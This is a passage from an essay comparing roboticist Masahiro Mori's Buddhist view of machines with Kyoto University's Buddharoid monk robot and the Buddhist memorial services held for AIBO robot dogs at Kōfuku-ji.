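Unlike the chanting robots and Mindar, Kyoto University's robot monk, Buddharoid, replies to the person in front of it. Seiji Kumagai, a professor and monk, had already developed a series of Buddhist chatbots with the company Teraverse. One of them, BuddhaBot-Plus, runs on ChatGPT. Kyoto University's *BuddhaBot, Buddhist dialogue AI, marks its first overseas release* (2025) announced that monks in Bhutan would get access to it. Feedback from Bhutan suggested that a body would be important in religious settings, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Group Develops Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot*.

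The team put the chatbot into a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 130 cm tall, and showed it to reporters at the Kyoto temple Shōren-in in February 2026. News reports call its AI "trained on Buddhist scriptures". Kyoto University's *Development of Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot 'Buddharoid'* (2026) describes a two-step process in which the system produces a reply from phrases in the scriptures and OpenAI's general language model then interprets and explains it. The robot walks at a solemn pace and puts its palms together.

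The university expects that humanoid robots could take over rituals and teaching that only people have performed until now. Iikura-Gross, in *Kyoto University Team Made an AI Buddharoid*, reports the more modest hope that the robot will assist priests at temples that have too few. The university's announcement gives no price, and no temple appears to use the robot regularly.

### Who connects these robots with Mori?

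Scholars made the connection between Mori's view and these robots. Rambelli quotes Mori at length and calls him one of the most influential proponents of the "animated nature" of robots. That label is misleading, since Mori did not claim to know whether an object can have a mind. Rambelli also objects that Mori treats emptiness as a life-force running through the universe, contrary to traditional doctrine, and places him among modern Buddhist thinkers who depart from orthodoxy.

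Rambelli finds an older basis for robot priests in the teaching, also discussed by Dōgen, that insentient things preach the Dharma (the Buddha's teaching). This teaching gives robot priests limited support. In the usual East Asian version, only an enlightened person can hear insentient things preach, so an ordinary mourner would get nothing from a robot's preaching. Where Buddhists drop that restriction, the mourner could learn as much from other insentient things, such as the coffin, as from the robot.

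The people who made the robots don't seem to have drawn on Mori. Hills's report from Yokohama and Web Japan's account of Motooka do not mention him, and neither do the statements that Nissei Eco's adviser gave the press. Kyoto University's announcement lists earlier religious robots, including Mindar, Pepper and two Christian ones, but does not mention Mori, Japan's best-known Buddhist roboticist. Jackson and colleagues discuss the uncanny valley, which was Mori's idea, but cite other people for it. As a Buddhist scholar working on robots, Kumagai may well know Mori's book, but nothing he has published about Buddharoid shows its influence.

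### What is left for people to do?

The students at Robocon benefited because building a robot took all their attention, but a family that hires Pepper can ignore the robot entirely. The Yokohama chapel went further by storing the date of death on a computer, so relatives did not even have to remember it. Renting a robot because it costs less than a priest also treats it mainly as cheap labour, whereas Mori wanted people to recognise the Buddha-nature in a machine while they used it.

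The finished service can be partly defended on Mori's view. Mori liked useful robots, and a village without a priest is better off with a funeral chanted by a machine than with no funeral. If mourners chanted along, as worshippers did at Hōtoku-ji, the robot would be closer to the revolving library than to a hired substitute. But neither the chapel nor Nissei Eco seems to have asked mourners to do this. The chapel also used its robot to sell expensive graves, which did nothing to restrain greed.

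Buddharoid comes closer to Mori's view, because a person has to put a problem into words before the robot can respond. APP's *Kyoto University develops AI monk robot equipped with Buddhist scriptures* reports that Kumagai asked it for advice about personal relationships at the unveiling. The robot told him to reflect on his closeness to the people concerned and "maintain an inner balance". The advice is bland, but it directs the questioner back to his own mind, where Mori thought the work had to be done. Someone who acted on it would have learned from a robot in roughly the way Mori had in mind.

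The case against such robots fitting Mori's view is that an answer can save a person the trouble of thinking. Zhaozhou's "no" and the temple priest's question to Mori's colleagues about freedom both left people with a problem to think about. BuddhaBot-Plus, by contrast, is designed to explain every passage it quotes. A teacher could still use it well by having students argue with its replies, and the monks in Bhutan may be better placed to do that than a visitor with one question.

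The builders of Buddharoid may have gained more from it than its users will, because teaching a machine to bow and to walk as people do in a temple requires close attention to those movements. But they bought the body from one company and the language model from another. In their announcement, they look ahead to humanoids trained on management philosophy that could work as business consultants, and they don't mention the "step back" from greed that Mori asked of engineers.

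## Do memorial services for AIBO robot dogs honour machines as Mori asked?

The services for AIBO come closer to Mori's teaching than Mindar or most robot priests do, mainly because the firm behind the services afterwards dismantles the robots and uses their parts to repair others. But the owners mourn a pet rather than a machine, and Mori had a low opinion of what pet robots do for people. The priest who designed the rite shares several of Mori's ideas, though he seems to have arrived at them in a different way.

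### From repair shop to temple

Sony sold about 150,000 AIBOs between 1999 and 2006. *In Japan, robot dogs are for life* (Suzuki, 2015) reports that the company kept a repair "clinic" open until March 2014, then left owners to manage by themselves. A 70-year-old woman whose AIBO stopped moving two months after the clinic closed told Suzuki she had never thought "there was a limit to his life".

Some owners turned to A-Fun, a firm in Chiba Prefecture where former Sony technicians repair products that manufacturers no longer support. Nobody there had worked on AIBO, and Satō writes in *Remembering AIBO* that the first repair took four months. Sony had stopped making parts, so A-Fun bought old robots at online auctions until owners began donating broken ones. The staff called these robots donors, as in organ donation. A-Fun's head, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, wanted to show these treasured machines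 respect and pray for their souls before dismantling them. One of his engineers lived near Kōfuku-ji, a 450-year-old temple in Isumi, and suggested a service to its head priest.

The priest held the first service in January 2015. Reports call him either Ōi Bungen or Ōi Fumihiko, two readings of the same name. *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Satō and Burch, 2018) counts 17 robots, while Suzuki and Baffelli count 19. In *AIBOにみる「修理の心得」* (2025), Mohri and Norimatsu's article on the ethos of repair, Norimatsu dates the start of the services to January 2014. That is probably a slip, since Sony's clinic was still open then and Mohri gives 2015.

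### The service of April 2018

*Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes the sixth service, which the anthropologist Daniel White attended. The 109 robots faced Ōi and about fifty people from a three-tiered altar covered in white linen. Ōi began by chanting rapidly from the Lotus Sutra, the main scripture of his Nichiren school, to comfort the robots' spirits. He then moved along the row waving prayer beads to free the spirits from their mechanical bodies. Next he sat down and chanted an *ekōmon*, a prayer that passes the merit of a service on to the dead. He thanked the guests and talked about what people can learn from robots about life and Buddha-nature. Palro, a small humanoid robot built to talk with elderly people, ended the service by reciting a sutra with two dog-like robots. Afterwards A-Fun's employees, who outnumbered the owners present, packed the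 AIBOs into boxes for the repair centre.

KPBS's *In Japan, Old Robot Dogs Get A Buddhist Send Off* reports 114 robots at what seems to be the same service, and about 800 across all the services up to then. Burch writes that each robot wore a tag with its own name and its owner's, and that the services are closed to the public, with A-Fun's staff standing in for the families.

The services have continued since. Norimatsu places the thirteenth in fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025, and still described them as a current activity in September 2025. It is unclear whether A-Fun has held another. Owners of the newer aibo, which Sony launched in 2018, do not yet depend on A-Fun for repairs. According to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026), Sony announced in June 2026 that it would stop selling aibo in Japan once stocks ran out but would continue to repair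 it. ABC News reported in *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) that the robots had sold out and production had ended by November. Sony now runs its own "adoption program", repairing donated robots and placing them in hospitals.

### Needles, dolls and donors

Funerals for objects predate A-Fun. People in Japan have held Buddhist memorial rites, called *kuyō*, for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603. White and Katsuno note that the needle rites also drew on folk traditions outside Buddhism. The funeral company Hakkoden started a yearly kuyō for dolls after people told it that they didn't feel right putting childhood toys in the rubbish. It received about 3,000 dolls and stuffed animals the first year and 50,000 in 2024, according to SoraNews24's *Buddhist monks in Japan preparing to hold funeral service* (2025).

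People hold a kuyō for a needle or a doll when they have finished with it, but an AIBO has its kuyō between its time with an owner and its use for parts. KPBS quotes Norimatsu as telling reporters that A-Fun wants to "return the souls to the owners and make the robot a machine", and that it takes no parts before the funeral. He had told Suzuki that owners feel their AIBOs have souls as long as they are together. On this account the soul is something like the owner's attachment, which would explain how a priest can return it to the owner.

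Norimatsu's rite turns an AIBO from a family member into a machine so that technicians may open it. As Mori understood Buddha-nature, a robot could not lose it in this way, and a leg motor would have as much of it on A-Fun's workbench as it had inside the dog. He asked people to respect the machine as a machine, including while they repair it.

The needle rites fit this part of Mori's teaching better, since nobody thinks of a needle as a relative. Ōi has moved some way in the same direction. At first he put flowers and fruit on the altar, as at any Buddhist service, but he later added pliers, wire cutters and circuit testers, which, according to Satō, Ōi thought might suit the robots better.

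### What Ōi learned from AIBO

Ōi told White and Katsuno that his teachers had taught him that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have Buddha-nature, as Mori also believed. He said he hadn't understood this until he met AIBO, and then he did so "not through thinking but through feeling". When the two anthropologists pressed him to say what about the robot had made the difference, he smiled and answered, in English, "Divine mercy".

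That answer is partly a joke, and it leaves out the step from a robot dog to a mountain. Mori tried to supply that step with his argument about cars and thermostats, but he too thought it was not enough. Kimura explains that Mori avoided the usual Japanese spelling of *rikai*, "understanding", because its second character means "take apart", and replaced that character with one that means "meet". In Kimura's reading of Mori, someone who grasps emptiness only with the intellect will still separate living things from robots in practice. Ōi could have said the same. Mori came to see Buddha-nature everywhere through designing robots, and Ōi came to the same view through conducting their funerals.

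Ōi wrote the *ekōmon* himself for the second service, in 2015, instead of using the customary verses. In it he recounts the history of technology from the industrial revolution to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. He then calls technology a scalar, a quantity that has only a size, such as temperature, and says it is neither right nor wrong. When it passes through human hands, he says, it becomes a vector, which also has a direction, as velocity does. He warns that humanity will fall into crisis if people choose a negative direction.

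Mori also thought that technology can serve good or bad, but he was more definite that the hands involved include the engineers'. According to White and Katsuno, Sony's engineers gave AIBO simulated emotions, four stages of growth and a rule that it should "attend to and love its owners". They also let it answer back, since a little disobedience makes a robot seem alive. The engineers had therefore shaped AIBO's behaviour before any owner switched it on. Ōi's "human hands" could include the designers' hands, but he does not say so. Dynamite and radium helped people at first and later made them suffer, which he says is the way of the world and "cannot be helped".

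In the same prayer, Ōi says that all things are connected and that living and lifeless things seem separate only because people observe them superficially. Mori agreed, and called the opposition between the two a mistake. But Ōi told Satō in an interview that human sensitivity links living creatures and objects. For Mori, a robot and a person depend on the same web of conditions whether or not anybody is sensitive to it.

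Ōi also told Satō that AIBO is a machine without feelings that "acts as a mirror for human emotions", so owners see themselves in it. Mori, too, believed that people could see themselves more clearly through a machine. But the owners Ōi describes see their affection reflected, while Mori's drivers and engineers were supposed to see their own faults.

Ōi and Mori differ most clearly on consciousness. Ōi said his teachers had taught him that "everything has consciousness", and he treats this as the meaning of universal Buddha-nature. White and Katsuno were puzzled by this equation, among other things. Mori did not equate Buddha-nature with consciousness, and he left open whether an object can have a mind. Ōi's view is also hard to reconcile with his statement that AIBO has no feelings, unless he means a consciousness that feels nothing. He may not intend it as a firm doctrine, since the prayer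 ends by addressing AIBO and the spirit "seemingly within the machine", and the Japanese phrase leaves open whether there is a spirit.

These similarities do not show that Ōi learned from Mori. Ōi told White and Katsuno that his sources were his Nichiren training, Wiener, the sociologist Durkheim and the philosopher Bergson, and he had several physics books in front of him when they talked. Mori had also read Wiener, an obvious common source for the two men's interest in cybernetics. Ōi might easily have come across Mori's book while reading about robots, but he does not appear to have mentioned it. Norimatsu traces his own ideas to Sony's founding prospectus, in which the company promised to take responsibility for its products to the end.

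White and Katsuno mention Mori only in one endnote, attached to a remark that Buddhists, like followers of Shinto, have believed that objects have spirits. They note that Mori wrote extensively about how Buddhist philosophy shaped his engineering, but they do not connect him with Ōi or the services. Baffelli discusses AIBO funerals and Mori in the same chapter, but compares Mori with the head priest of Kōdai-ji, not with Ōi.

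### Mori's opinion of pet robots

In the 2014 book where he called robots enlightened, Mori also discussed the comfort that people get from pet robots. Kimura quotes him as judging that the inner life such robots foster in people is of a low order, which Kimura finds an unusual thing for a roboticist to say. Kimura mentions this while explaining Mori's "step back" from greed, to make clear that Mori was not telling people to be satisfied with lesser things.

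This is the best evidence that Mori would not have been impressed by the AIBO services, since they depend entirely on the attachment he thought little of. His reasons were probably that a pet robot comforts its owner and requires little in return, whereas the students at Robocon had to forget themselves in their work, and that Sony designed and sold AIBO's affection.

But Mori published the remark before the first service, and he was writing about keeping a pet robot, which is easier for an owner than giving one up. In a letter that KPBS quotes, one owner wrote "Please help other Aibos" and described crying over the decision to say goodbye. Giving up a robot one loves so that strangers can keep theirs is much closer to Buddhist practice than being soothed by it. It is unknown how many donors feel this way, because the evidence is a few letters that reporters chose to print, and most owners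 do not attend the service.

A-Fun's treatment of the robots also counts in its favour. Norimatsu writes in Mohri and Norimatsu that his starting point was unease about mass production, consumption and disposal. The firm uses donated robots for parts, or repairs them and finds them new owners, such as homes for the elderly or children's hospitals, on the strict condition that nobody resells them. Mori accepted that people may dismantle a robot, so he is unlikely to have objected to using one AIBO's legs to repair another, though he might not have thought a funeral necessary first.

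A-Fun's repair supervisor, Hiroshi Funabashi, told Suzuki that he restores old AIBOs to health without adding functions. Norimatsu recalls that staff once replaced an AIBO's scratched face, but put the old one back after the owner complained that this was not their child. He concluded that repairing a thing means repairing its owner's heart. The owner accepted the robot's flaws, as Mori advised, but cared about one robot in particular, whereas Mori wanted people to see Buddha-nature in every machine.

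### Who profits from the funerals?

A-Fun repairs AIBOs and needs parts from defunct ones to stay in business. A respectful funeral makes it easier for owners to donate their robots, and the press coverage brings in customers. Norimatsu told White and Katsuno that the ceremonies had contributed to his company's success and to Sony's decision to bring the robot back in 2018. The anthropologists accept the claim about Sony but quote nobody there who confirms it. Kōfuku-ji receives donations for the services, as temples customarily do. White and Katsuno also cite scholars who link the growth of kuyō for objects in the late twentieth century to temples' search for new income.

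Norimatsu and Ōi both firmly deny that money drives the services, and Ōi has scolded other researchers for misunderstanding kuyō in this way. A-Fun's conduct gives their denial some support. In early 2015 the firm had more than 180 robots on its waiting list and too few parts, yet it would not open a donated robot before the funeral. White and Katsuno report that it holds a service only once about a hundred robots have arrived. This willingness to wait suggests that the firm cares about more than parts. But the rule could also bring in more parts by persuading more owners to donate, so it doesn't prove what the organisers' motives are.

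Mori judged a practice by whether it restrains greed, and he did not object to useful businesses. Repairing a twenty-year-old robot restrains greed better than selling a new one. If the funerals helped persuade Sony to launch another expensive pet, they also encouraged greed. White and Katsuno warn that companies may exploit people who feel affection for such robots, for instance by collecting data about their emotions.

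### Is it "Japanese animism"?

Foreign reports often attribute the services to a Japanese belief that spirits live in objects. Baffelli gives the example of a 2020 Channel 4 documentary that featured an AIBO funeral and described the Japanese as "spiritual about their technology". MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* recounts a Japanese professor's argument that Shinto had made it easier for Japan to integrate robots into society. It also calls Shinto the official national religion, a status Shinto lost in the 1940s.

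Baffelli objects that such explanations treat "the Japanese" as if they all thought alike. She draws on the historian Yulia Frumer, who argues that people in Japan feel friendly towards robots because roboticists "consciously designed" them to evoke pleasant cultural associations. The religion scholar Jolyon Thomas criticises roboticists who conflate animism with animation. As White and Katsuno report his argument, the two words share a root, but a cartoon robot that seems alive is not an object of religious belief. The anthropologist Fabio Gygi also distinguishes animism from the techniques that make things seem alive. In his studies of dolls, he writes that owners do not think of their dolls as living, although the dolls "become more than mere things".

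The history of AIBO supports these critics. The 2,000 robots set aside for American buyers sold out in four days, so AIBO also appealed to people outside Japan. The funerals began about fifteen years after AIBO went on sale, when one firm ran short of parts. Hsu, in *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, attributes them to general human psychology as well as Japanese attitudes. A technology consultant told White and Katsuno that he believes his possessions have spirits because he wants to believe it. The two anthropologists conclude that people learn to sense life in robots through play, and that the companies selling the robots do much to encourage this.

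The critics cannot dismiss the animist explanation altogether, because some of the people involved give it themselves. Ōi told reporters that "all things have a bit of soul", and in his prayer he credits the Japanese with a special sensibility that could save civilisation. The head priest of Kōdai-ji believes that Japanese visitors take to Mindar more easily than foreigners do. These remarks are better evidence of how the priests like to describe their country than of why an owner in Tokyo sends a robot to Isumi.

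Mori's position is no better as evidence of a national outlook. Kimura suspects that it is unusual even among Japanese roboticists. Few of those he had met connected the robots they built with how they should live, and when they took up philosophy, they usually wanted help with a technical problem, such as how to make a machine recognise things. Kimura admits that he knows only a few roboticists.
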